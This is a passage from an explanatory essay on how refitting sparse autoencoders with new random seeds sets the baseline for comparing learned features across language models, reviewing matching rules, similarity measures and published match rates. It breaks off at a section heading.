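# Seed-to-seed variation as the baseline for comparing learned features across language models

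## Why a refit of the same model sets the scale

Sparse autoencoders are small neural networks that break a language model's internal states into parts a person can inspect. To compare two language models, researchers can fit one to each model and count how many parts from the first have a counterpart in the second. This count depends partly on chance, because every fit starts from random numbers. Two fits to the same model that differ only in those numbers produce partly different sets of parts. The size of that disagreement gives researchers a scale for judging a difference between two models.

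### Activations, sparse autoencoders and features

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of activations for each token, which is a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. Single coordinates of these vectors are hard to interpret because each one often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore work from the hypothesis that the model stores concepts as directions in activation space, and that it stores more concepts than the space has coordinates.

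A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding such directions. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as an encoder followed by a decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

Here $x$ is one activation with $d$ coordinates. The encoder turns it into $n$ numbers, where $n$ is usually many times $d$, and ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a sum of directions, $\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{pre}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$. Each unit $i$ is called a feature, or latent, and the $n$ features together are called the dictionary. A feature's encoder row determines when it fires and how strongly, and its decoder vector $d_i$ is the direction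 it adds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe one feature that fires on percent signs and another that fires on adverbs of frequency such as "often".

With so many features available, the SAE could rebuild every activation from a dense mixture that nobody can interpret, so training has to keep most of $z$ at zero. The ReLU version does this with a penalty, the L1 norm of $z$, which is the sum of the firing strengths:

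$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

A researcher tunes $\lambda$ until a suitable number of features fire on a typical token. As a side effect, the penalty pushes all firing strengths towards zero, including those of features that should fire. Gao and colleagues recommend a different encoder, $z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}))$, which keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Because $k$ fixes the sparsity directly, the loss is only the reconstruction error.

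### What the random seed changes

Training starts with random weights in the encoder and decoder and adjusts them over thousands of steps, each on a small batch of activations. The seed is an integer that initializes the random number generator, which determines the starting weights and often the order of the batches. The recipe is everything else (data, architecture, size, sparsity, and number of steps).

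Studies differ in what the seed controls. Paulo and Belrose changed only the starting weights and fed both SAEs the same data in the same order. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), the seed also determines the text samples. Yeung (2026), in *How Small Can We Go?*, separated the effect of starting weights from that of data order. Retraining with the same seed on the same stored activations reproduced the SAE exactly. Changing both the starting weights and the data order kept 23.0% of the features, and changing only the starting weights kept 23.3%, so different starting weights are enough to produce the disagreement.

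The starting weights matter because the SAE loss is not convex. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so a path that keeps going downhill reaches the same lowest level from any starting point. The SAE loss has many valleys because it multiplies encoder weights by decoder weights and switches features on and off. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in an idealised setting, the loss is piecewise biconvex. While the pattern of which features fire on which concepts stays the same, the loss is convex in the decoder for a fixed encoder and in the encoder for a fixed decoder, but not necessarily in both together.

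Their smallest example has two concepts, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an SAE with two features, only one of which may fire at a time. The best solution gives each concept its own feature and has a loss of zero. If instead the first feature fires on both concepts with decoder vector (½, ½) and the second never fires, the SAE reconstructs each concept as (½, ½), with a squared error of ½, so the total loss is 1. The gradient of the loss at this point is still zero for both the encoder and the decoder, so gradient descent that arrives there stays there.

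Even a perfect loss would not guarantee a unique set of features. When the SAE has more features than there are concepts, Tang and colleagues' conditions for zero loss leave more unknowns than equations, and some solutions reconstruct everything without recovering any true direction. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) adapts a theorem under which two TopK dictionaries must agree up to order and scale. The theorem requires near-zero reconstruction error, an encoder that recovers the sparse code from the decoder's output, and data with a rich enough set of feature combinations. Nobody can check the last condition on real activations, and real SAEs don't meet the first. Yeung's, for example, left about 14% of the variance unexplained.

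### Matching features across two dictionaries

Feature 812 in one dictionary has no particular relation to feature 812 in another. Paulo and Belrose illustrate this with a copy of a trained SAE whose encoder rows are randomly shuffled and whose decoder columns are rearranged to match. The copy computes the same function with the same features, but comparing the weights position by position would make the two look like different networks. Researchers therefore have to pair the features before they can compare them.

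The problem is older than SAEs. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) matched the units of four image-recognition networks trained from different starting weights. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained the language model BERT 25 times so that others could distinguish the properties of a single run from those of the training procedure.

The simplest matching rule, nearest neighbour, pairs each feature in dictionary A with the most similar feature in dictionary B. The match rate is the share of A's features whose best similarity reaches a threshold, often 0.7. Several features in A may have the same partner, and the rate from A to B need not equal the rate from B to A. The mutual nearest neighbour rule counts a pair only if each feature is the other's best match. One-to-one matching gives every feature in A its own partner in B, using the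 Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total similarity. Song and colleagues report the average similarity over that pairing as a consistency score for the dictionary. The computation took them a few hours for 65,536 features.

The rules can give different answers on the same numbers. Take two invented dictionaries of three features each, with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
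|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

At a threshold of 0.7, nearest neighbour matching finds counterparts for all three features of A, but A1 and A2 share one. Mutual nearest neighbour matching drops A2 because B1 is closer to A1, leaving two of the three matched. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3 because that pairing has the highest total (1.95, against 1.90 for the next best), but only one of these pairs passes the threshold. Li and colleagues suggest that such cases may arise when, for example, one network uses six units to cover the variety of human faces and another uses five, so the sixth unit is matched with an almost unrelated one.

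Nearest neighbour and Hungarian matching give similar results in practice. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared the sets of features matched by each rule and found an overlap of 0.978, where 1 means identical sets. Paulo and Belrose also found nearly the same share of common features under both. Studies still define a match differently. Paulo and Belrose require a similarity of 0.7 in both the encoder and decoder vectors, with the same partner each time. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, use mutual nearest neighbours on decoder vectors alone, so their match rates are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's.

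### Two measures of similarity

All of these rules need a similarity score for each pair of features, and two are in common use. The cosine of the decoder vectors,

$$\cos(d_i, d'_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert\,\lVert d'_j \rVert},$$

is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. It needs only the weights of the two SAEs and no text. It does need a common activation space, in which each coordinate means the same thing for both dictionaries. Two fits at the same layer of one model meet that condition. Two separately trained models generally do not: if their activations differ in length the cosine does not exist, and if the lengths happen to agree, one can compute a number that has no clear meaning. Borobia and colleagues apply the cosine to a model and its pruned copies, in which some weights have become zero, and so rely on pruning to leave the coordinates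 in place.

Correlation of firing avoids this restriction. A researcher runs the same text through both models, records how strongly each feature fires on each token, and computes the Pearson correlation between the two records:

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(z_i - \mu_i)(z'_j - \mu'_j)]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma'_j}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each record. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) used this measure to compare Pythia, a transformer, with Mamba, which has a different architecture. They ran a million tokens through both models and matched each Pythia feature to the Mamba feature with the highest correlation.

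Correlating features across models requires their tokens to line up, which was easy for Wang and colleagues because both models split text in the same way. When Yeung shifted one record by a single token as a check, the correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.38. Correlations for rare features also need a lot of text to stabilize. Yeung counted only features that fire on more than 0.1% of tokens, about 40% of the dictionary, so the match rates leave out the rarer features, which are the majority.

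Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that high similarity on one measure does not guarantee it on the other. Two features can have identical decoder vectors and never fire together, or fire in perfect proportion with perpendicular decoder vectors, even when both SAEs rebuild the activations exactly. They also work out a milder case that is probably more common, in which one dictionary has a single feature where the other has several with the same direction, each covering part of the inputs. The decoder cosine between the single feature and any of the parts is 1. Their firing similarity, a version of the correlation that does not subtract the means, is the square root of the part's share of the total squared firing strength. This is 0.71 for two equal parts and 0.5 for four, so at a threshold of 0.7 the two-way split just passes as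 a match and the four-way split fails.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested how much this matters in image models. Li matched features across seeds by direction, removed a feature and, separately, its match, and compared the effects on the model's output. The two effects agreed within a set tolerance for only 12% to 70% of the pairs, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the SAE. The relative squared difference between what two features add to the activations is

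$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine between the firing records and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. With identical directions and equal strengths ($c = r = 1$) but $\rho = 0.5$, the error is 1, as large as if the second feature added nothing at all. Agreement in direction is one of three conditions, and a match rate built on decoder cosine tests only that one.

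### The argument for a refit baseline

Suppose a laboratory trains two models, P and Q, on different data. It fits a dictionary of 10,000 features to each and finds that 4,000 of P's features, or 40%, have a counterpart in Q. It then fits a second dictionary to P, using the same recipe with a new seed, and finds that 4,200 features, or 42%, have a counterpart in the first. The 40% match rate therefore doesn't show that P and Q differ in 60% of their features, since two dictionaries fitted to the same model match at almost the same rate.

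Nothing about P changed between those two fits, so the 5,800 mismatches come from the fitting. The comparison with Q produces 200 more. Whether those 200 are more than noise depends on how much the match rate varies from one refit to the next, but the results don't support the claim that the models differ in 60% of their features. If the refit had matched at 90%, the same 40% match between P and Q would have been strong evidence that they represent different things. The match rate between P and Q therefore can't be interpreted without the refit baseline.

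A result close to the baseline does not prove that the models are alike. The features that fail to match between P and Q may differ from those that fail to match between two fits to P. A real difference could also be among features that the SAE recovers unreliably, where variation between refits would hide it. The laboratory can conclude only that its method detects little difference beyond its own variation.

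*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of training recipes, notes that comparing one run of recipe A with one run of recipe B assumes that a second run of A would score the same as the first. It compares checking this to measuring one object twice to learn the precision of a ruler. Yeung ran into the same problem while testing whether researchers can compress stored activations before training an SAE on them. Rounding the activations to 16 bits kept 60.6% of the features, which on its own looks like serious damage, but changing one value in a million by the smallest possible step kept only 70.5%. A new seed, as above, kept far fewer than either. Yeung concluded that the number of features kept can only be interpreted against controls, with an identical rerun at the top of the scale and a new seed at the bottom.

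The control must use the same recipe, matching rule, threshold and similarity measure as the comparison. Yeung's seed-to-seed agreement changed with the model, the layer and the length of training, so a baseline from one setting would be inaccurate for another. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) calls taking the baseline from a different recipe the borrowed-null error. The scale also needs a chance floor as its lower end, because two dictionaries of random directions do not score exactly zero.

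### Three sources of randomness

Similarity scores vary with the evaluation sample as well as the seed, because different documents give different firing correlations even when the weights are fixed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) isolates this kind of noise by repeating each evaluation five times on one fixed SAE. For one group of scores, the standard deviation was between 16% and 39% of the mean in some settings. Suvorikova and colleagues likewise hold the trained SAEs fixed and compute confidence intervals over documents. The null hypothesis here is that the scores of two particular dictionaries differ by no more than a fresh sample of text would produce. More text shrinks this uncertainty towards zero but leaves the disagreement between seeds unchanged, so a match rate with a very narrow interval over documents can still differ by many points in another fit.

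A refit baseline measures the variation that comes from fitting the dictionary. The null hypothesis is that dictionaries from two different models are at least as similar as two dictionaries fit to the same model. Rejecting it supports the claim that the two models' activations differ in a way the SAE detects. It does not show what caused the difference, because two models trained with the same recipe also differ.

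A claim about causes must account for the third source of variation, the model's own training run. Sellam and colleagues distinguish the artifact, a single trained model, from the procedure that produced it, and a study of one artifact supports conclusions only about that artifact. For a claim about the procedure, the null hypothesis is that changing the procedure alters the model no more than rerunning the original does. Testing this requires reruns, which take a lot of compute. Each of the 25 BERT models took about four and a half days to train on 16 of Google's TPU chips. But skipping reruns can be misleading. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the variation between training runs was roughly twice the evaluation error that papers usually report.

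Wang and colleagues treat the last two sources as nested, since a change of architecture requires a new training run, which in turn requires a new dictionary fit. They therefore set their comparison of Pythia with Mamba beside two baselines, one using a Pythia model trained from another seed and the other using a second set of SAEs on the original Pythia. The rerun baseline should lie at or below the refit baseline, because it also includes the noise of the fit.

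The two baselines can lead to opposite conclusions about the same result. Suppose that two fits to P match at 90%, while P and a rerun of P match at 41%, close to the 40% for P and Q. P and Q then differ far more than the fitting can explain, but only about as much as two models trained with P's own recipe, so the laboratory has no evidence that changing the data had any effect.

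## How far two fits to the same model disagree

Paulo and Belrose measured the 42% refit rate used in the laboratory example on Pythia 160M, an open language model with 160 million parameters. They trained two SAEs on the output of its sixth MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Each SAE had 32,768 features and learned from the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, the text collection Pythia was trained on. The two training runs differed only in the SAEs' starting weights.

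### Shared features and orphans

The two SAEs shared 42% of their features under Paulo and Belrose's rule, which counts a feature as shared if the encoder and decoder matchings both pair it with the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. When the two matchings paired a feature with different partners, both cosines were usually low, so few features failed only because their partners differed. Two SAEs trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B, a model about fifty times larger, had about 131,000 features each and shared only 30%.

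The cosines of the matched pairs form two peaks. Pairs in the upper peak have similar directions and tend to fire in similar contexts. Pairs in the lower peak are mostly unrelated features, paired only because the one-to-one matching had to match them with something. Paulo and Belrose call the features in these pairs orphans. Because few pairs fall between the peaks, the match rate depends less on the exact threshold than it would if the cosines formed one broad peak around 0.7.

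They then trained seven more SAEs with new seeds and compared all 36 pairs. On average, about 35% of the features in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had an independent 42% chance of appearing in each other SAE, only about 1.3% (0.58⁸) would be missing from all eight. Some features must therefore recur almost every time and others almost never, so the 42% average describes neither group well.

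The share of features found in only one SAE fell slowly as the number of seeds grew. A curve that levels off above zero fitted this decline significantly better than one that keeps falling towards zero. Some features might therefore stay unmatched however many SAEs one trains, but nine SAEs are too few to be confident about that.

### Unmatched features can still be interpretable

Paulo and Belrose used automated interpretability to test whether orphans are simply noise, which a researcher could discard before comparing the remaining features. A language model wrote a short explanation of each feature, and they scored the explanation by how well it separated 100 passages on which the feature fires from 100 on which it doesn't. The average score was 0.72 out of 1. Features found in more of the nine SAEs scored higher on average, but a substantial fraction of those found in only one SAE also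 scored well.

One orphan, for example, fires on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. Its partner in the second SAE fires on characters embedded in longer words, and the two have a similarity of 0.10. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair for its contrast, so it is not typical, but it shows what a researcher can miss by training only one SAE.

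When a feature appears in one model's dictionary but not another's, the cause may be variation between fits rather than a difference between the models. Suppose P's dictionary contains a clear feature for court citations and Q's does not. A second dictionary for P might lack the feature too. Being easy to interpret does not make a feature reproducible, though it can make the apparent difference between the models more convincing. A researcher therefore has to check the feature against refits of P before treating its absence from Q's dictionary as evidence that Q doesn't represent court citations separately.

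### Larger dictionaries have lower match rates

Paulo and Belrose repeated the comparison with other settings and found that larger dictionaries overlap less. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, report match rates for three dictionary sizes. They used text embeddings from Google's Gemini Embedding 2, which turns a whole passage into a single vector. At each size they trained two TopK SAEs with different seeds and counted one-to-one matches with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. The match rate was 91.8% with 512 features, 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768. For the largest size they also raised $k$, the number of active features, from 32 to 64, so dictionary size may not explain all of the last drop.

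The number of matched features rose from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856, even as the match rate fell. Peng and colleagues have a theory that would explain both trends. They propose that a model's representations are built from a fixed set of basic features, which they call atoms, and that larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common in the training data. If so, a large dictionary should contain nearly every feature that a small one recovers reliably, plus many rarer features that the large one recovers less reliably. Consistent with this, 72.6% of the features in their 4,096-feature dictionary had a match in each of five larger dictionaries.

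Paulo and Belrose instead conclude from the falling match rate that SAEs seem to diverge as they grow, which counts against a universal set of features. We can't tell from the match rate which reading is right, because it is a fraction of a growing total. Under either reading, a baseline from a 4,096-feature dictionary is much too high for comparing models with 32,768-feature dictionaries.

### More active features can also lower the match rate

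Raising $k$ reduced the overlap in Paulo and Belrose's TopK SAEs. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia 70M, using three seeds for each of three values of $k$. They called a feature stable if its nearest neighbour in each of the other two SAEs had a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7. After a billion training tokens, 64.2% of features were stable at $k = 64$, 55.7% at $k = 128$ and 3.4% at $k = 256$.

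Much of the collapse at $k = 256$ comes from dead features, which never fire. They made up 69.3% of the dictionary, compared with less than 2% at the lower values of $k$. But even among features that fired at least 100 times in a test set of 1.31 million tokens, only about 16% were stable. Lowering the similarity threshold to suit the SAEs at $k = 256$ gave a stable share of at most 15%, so the threshold doesn't explain the collapse. One likely reason is that the activations have only 512 coordinates, so an SAE that can use 256 directions for every token is barely sparse and can probably rebuild the activations well from many different sets of directions.

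Song and colleagues varied $k$ on synthetic data, where they knew the true features, and found that agreement between seeds fell when $k$ was very small or very large. A large $k$ leaves the SAE's features too loosely constrained, while a small $k$ keeps it from using all the features present in an input, so it represents them inconsistently. The best $k$ depends on the data, and nobody knows it in advance for a real model.

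### Longer training brings fits closer together

Two fits also agree more after longer training. Lim and colleagues counted a feature as stable if it recurred in both other SAEs and unstable if it recurred in neither, leaving out those that recurred in just one. The stable share of the remaining features rose from 15% after 50 million training tokens to 76% after a billion. A baseline taken from a short trial run will therefore underestimate how well dictionaries from full-length runs should match.

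*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared feature. On Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, it tests both ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active features per token across a batch instead of the number for each token.

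| Training tokens | Shared with the reference, BatchTopK | Shared with the reference, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The two dictionaries in each comparison were trained on different amounts of data, so these figures are not refit baselines. They may also be higher than independent fits would give, because the two runs probably began from the same weights, as Paulo and Belrose report for Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched features have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the runs had been initialized independently.

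Good reconstruction, which most researchers check before using an SAE, is no evidence that its features would recur in another fit to the same model. Ghosh and colleagues measured how well Gemma predicts the next token when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. They scored this on a scale where 1 means prediction is as good as with the original activations and 0 means it is as poor as with the activations set to zero. The BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million tokens scored on average only 0.007 below the reference, but in the feature comparison, such an SAE shared just 2.2% of its features with the reference.

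Many features had a recognizable counterpart long before their directions became close enough to pass the threshold, so the low match rate at 5 million tokens doesn't mean that the dictionaries were unrelated. At that point, the encoder and decoder matchings chose the same partner for 66.6% of the BatchTopK features, but the average decoder cosine was only 0.454.

### The effect of the activation function is disputed

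Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. They made this comparison on GPT-2, where earlier studies had reported that more than 90% of features recurred. Those studies used ReLU SAEs with fewer features, and both choices favour a high match rate.

Song and colleagues found the opposite order. They trained seven kinds of SAE on Pythia 160M, and TopK and BatchTopK had the highest consistency scores, well above the standard ReLU version. Several differences between the studies could explain the reversal. Song and colleagues searched for the settings that gave each kind of SAE its highest consistency, whereas Paulo and Belrose matched the SAEs on sparsity. Song and colleagues' score is also an average cosine over all features, and their ReLU SAEs had many features that rarely fired and matched poorly, which lowered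 the average.

Ghosh and colleagues' figures are closer to Paulo and Belrose's result, since the ReLU SAEs matched their reference better than the BatchTopK SAEs at every budget. This held on both Pythia 160M and the larger Qwen3-8B. But comparing short and long training runs may favour whichever SAE settles early, so it doesn't show which would agree more across seeds at full length. Whether ReLU or TopK gives more reproducible features probably depends on the other settings.

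Overlap also depends on where in the model the features are fitted. Paulo and Belrose found similar overlap across Pythia's middle layers and less in the early layers and the last one. They also compared MLP outputs with the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Features fitted to MLP outputs overlapped more in GPT-2 and in SmolLM, another small model, but not in Pythia.

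### A baseline is valid only for its own recipe

The match rates in the table below all come from comparing SAEs that differ only in their seed. They range from 3.4% to 91.8%.

| Study | Activations | Dictionary | A match requires | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, MLP output | 32,768 features | encoder and decoder, one other SAE | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP output | about 131,000 features | encoder and decoder, one other SAE | 30% |
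| Peng and colleagues | Gemini text embeddings | 512 features, k = 32 | decoder, one other SAE | 91.8% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini text embeddings | 4,096 features, k = 32 | decoder, one other SAE | 87.0% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini text embeddings | 32,768 features, k = 64 | decoder, one other SAE | 54.5% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, residual stream | 8,192 features, k = 64 | decoder, both of two other SAEs | 64.2% |
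| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, residual stream | 8,192 features, k = 128 | decoder, both of two other SAEs | 55.7% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, residual stream | 8,192 features, k = 256 | decoder, both of two other SAEs | 3.4% |

A baseline from the wrong row can make two models look more different or more alike than they are. Suppose a laboratory compares two models using Lim and colleagues' recipe at $k = 128$ and finds that 56% of features match. If it uses the 64.2% measured at $k = 64$ as its baseline, it will report that the models differ by about 8 points. But two fits to the same model also match on 56% of features at $k = 128$, so the apparent difference comes entirely from the choice of $k$.

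Conversely, a baseline measured with larger dictionaries can hide a real difference. Suppose two sets of embeddings match at 70% when the dictionaries have 512 features. They would seem more alike than two fits to the same embeddings if compared with the 54.5% that Peng and colleagues measured with 32,768 features. But the correct baseline for 512 features is 91.8%, more than 20 points above their match.

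The same problem arises when two dictionaries are fitted with different recipes. Peng and colleagues matched their 512-feature dictionary at $k = 32$ with another of the same size, fitted to the same embeddings at $k = 128$. The match rate was 76.0%, about 16 points below the rate when only the seed changed. For the 32,768-feature dictionary, raising $k$ from 64 to 128 lowered the match rate by only about 4 points. A researcher therefore can't correct for a mismatch in $k$ by subtracting a standard amount, and it is safer to use one recipe for every fit.

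### Predicting stability from a single run

Refitting takes time and computing power, so Lim and colleagues asked whether they could identify an SAE's stable features from that SAE alone. They calculated six statistics for each feature: how often it fires, how strongly it fires, how much the reconstruction error grows without it, the length of its encoder vector, its encoder bias and its neighbour crowding. Crowding is the average cosine between a feature's decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. They then fitted a logistic regression, which combines the six numbers into a score, to tell stable features from unstable ones.

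They measured its accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen stable feature gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unstable one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect predictor would give 1. At $k = 64$, the AUROC was 0.869 with all six statistics, 0.816 with crowding alone and 0.610 with firing frequency alone.

Lim and colleagues found that features in crowded regions recur across seeds more often than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, reasoning that every training run would have to learn a direction that nothing else can replace. The result could have been an artefact, because a feature in a crowded region has many neighbours in the other dictionary and might pass the threshold by matching the wrong one. To check, they measured how closely the firing of matched features correlated. The median correlation was 0.90 for matched features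 and at most 0.03 for the second-best match, so the matches were specific. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions correspond to important concepts that every training run has to represent.

The weak result for firing frequency seems to conflict with other findings. Song and colleagues grouped features by how often they fire and found an average cosine of 0.51 between seeds for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most frequent. Peng and colleagues found that frequency predicted well whether a feature recurs in larger dictionaries, with an AUROC of at least 0.80 for their larger SAEs. The conflict may arise partly because Lim and colleagues excluded features that fired fewer than 100 times (about 76 per million tokens). The same cutoff would remove Song and colleagues' two rarest groups, which have the lowest cosines.

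A predictor fitted on Pythia 70M worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models as predictors trained on those models. On GPT-2, its AUROC was 0.414, worse than chance, until Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's own ranges, which raised it to 0.772. The predictor also transferred poorly across training lengths, with an AUROC of only 0.697 when it was fitted after 50 million tokens and applied after a billion.

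Such a predictor could help a researcher choose which features to examine first. It doesn't replace a refit baseline, because AUROC measures only how well the predictor ranks stable features above unstable ones. A predictor can do this equally well for two dictionaries even if 15% of features are stable in one and 76% in the other. The baseline for a model comparison is the percentage of stable features, which only a refit measures directly.

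### Can better training remove the disagreement?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" and not a complete list of what the model uses. They compare finding features to dividing a space into categories. Several divisions can be useful, and each can be made finer. On this view, researchers should expect some disagreement between seeds and should not treat any single dictionary as the correct one.

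Song and colleagues think much of the disagreement is avoidable. They argue that researchers should choose SAE designs partly for consistency and report consistency as routinely as reconstruction and sparsity. One reason is that other groups reuse published SAEs and their feature descriptions, which is risky if the features depend on one seed. Another is that experiments that remove or amplify a feature assume it is well defined. They accept that a refit may not be the best use of a small budget in a one-off study, but they want researchers who skip it to say so as a limitation.

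Song and colleagues' main evidence is a consistency score of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M. This score is an average cosine, so it isn't directly comparable to Paulo and Belrose's 42%, which is the share of features above a threshold. Song and colleagues also report the distribution of cosines, which allows a rough comparison. About 83% of their matched pairs had a cosine of at least 0.58. That is much higher than 42%, but their threshold is lower and ignores the encoder, their dictionary is half the size, and they picked the settings that gave the highest consistency. Their result shows that a carefully chosen training recipe can produce high agreement, but not that Paulo and Belrose's SAEs were badly trained.

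Song and colleagues' synthetic experiments bear more directly on whether a true set of features exists. In one, they trained SAEs with 160 features on data built from 80 known features. The SAEs recovered the true features well, with an average cosine of 0.95, but agreed with each other at only 0.77. Each SAE had twice as many features as it needed, so there were several good candidates for the same true feature, and the choice among them varied with the seed. In another experiment, SAEs with 80 features were trained on data built from 800. They recovered the true features less well (0.75) and also agreed less with each other (0.60). SAEs trained from different seeds can therefore disagree even when there is a single true set of features, so Paulo and Belrose's measurements don't rule one out.

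High agreement wouldn't prove that the features are the true ones either. Song and colleagues warn that a consistent dictionary can still give plausible but wrong explanations of what a model does. All the SAEs in a comparison might share a bias from their design.

A researcher comparing two models doesn't need to settle this dispute, but benefits from a consistent recipe, because a high baseline makes a real difference between the models easier to detect. Choosing a recipe for consistency alone is risky, however. Peng and colleagues' most consistent dictionary had only 512 features, and it contained far fewer reproducible features than the larger dictionaries. Song and colleagues note that rare features, including those for less common languages and unusual behaviours, tend to be the least consistent. A recipe that leaves them out would raise the baseline but miss any difference between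 the models in those features.

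## What two fits share when single features do not match

A match rate can't distinguish two reasons a feature may have no counterpart in a second fit. The second fit may have missed that part of activation space, or it may have covered the same part with differently placed features. In the latter case, the fits share coverage that counting matched features doesn't measure. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same activations to try to tell these cases apart.

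### How often each feature recurs

Their main experiment used TopK SAEs with 16,384 features and $k = 64$, trained on a billion tokens at layer 7 of GPT-2's residual stream. All 96 saw the same activations in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. Gerasimov and colleagues took one SAE as the anchor and checked, for each of its features, how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. Dividing by 95 gives the feature's estimated reappearance probability:

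$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{s=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_j \cos\left(d_i, d_j^{(s)}\right) \ge 0.7\right]$$

They call a feature stable if it recurs in at least 91 of the 95 SAEs ($\hat{p}_i \geq 0.95$) and unstable if it recurs in at most four ($\hat{p}_i \leq 0.05$). Of the features, 52.2% were stable and 9.8% were unstable. The mean of $\hat{p}_i$ was about 0.75, which is also the average match rate between the anchor and one refit under this matching rule.

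Both groups also appeared in every other setting, which covered three layers each of GPT-2, Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, with three dictionary sizes. The unstable share ranged from 0.5% in a late layer of Gemma to 46.8% in Pythia's layer 7 with 65,536 features. More training did not remove the unstable group. In the main setting, its share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable features (0.3%) at about the same sparsity as the main TopK SAEs, which is consistent with Paulo and Belrose's side of the dispute over activation functions. However, the ReLU SAEs explained less of the variance in the activations (83.3%, compared with 89.2% for TopK).

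As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of features that recurred across seeds fell sharply, so the recurring features depend on what GPT-2 learned and not only on how the SAEs were trained. Automated explanations of the random model's features could still score well.

### Unstable features are rare and have small effects

Unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, and stable features on 0.44%. To compare what the groups contribute, Gerasimov and colleagues zeroed a random sample of stable features and, separately, four times as many unstable ones. At those frequencies, the unstable sample would fire about 1.6 times as often as the stable one (4 × 0.18 / 0.44). Removing the unstable sample still lowered the explained variance only slightly, while removing the stable one lowered it much more. The effect on GPT-2's next-token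 loss followed the same pattern when they fed the altered reconstructions back into the model.

These are averages over general web text, so the test doesn't show that a particular unstable feature is unimportant. A feature that fires on two tokens in a thousand could matter a great deal on those tokens and barely change the average.

The groups also respond to different kinds of text. Typical unstable features fire on words that start with "Tor" or contain "br", while stable ones fire on phrases such as "so as to" or on words for uncertainty. Among features with reasonably accurate explanations, the word "substring" appeared in the explanations for 38.9% of unstable features and 11.3% of stable ones. GPT-5 sorted 100 features into the two groups with 88% accuracy from their explanations alone.

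A laboratory that lists the features of P with no counterpart in Q should therefore expect the list to include many word-fragment features, even if Q is identical to P. From such a list, the laboratory could easily conclude that Q handles spelling differently.

### How two fits can share a plane but no features

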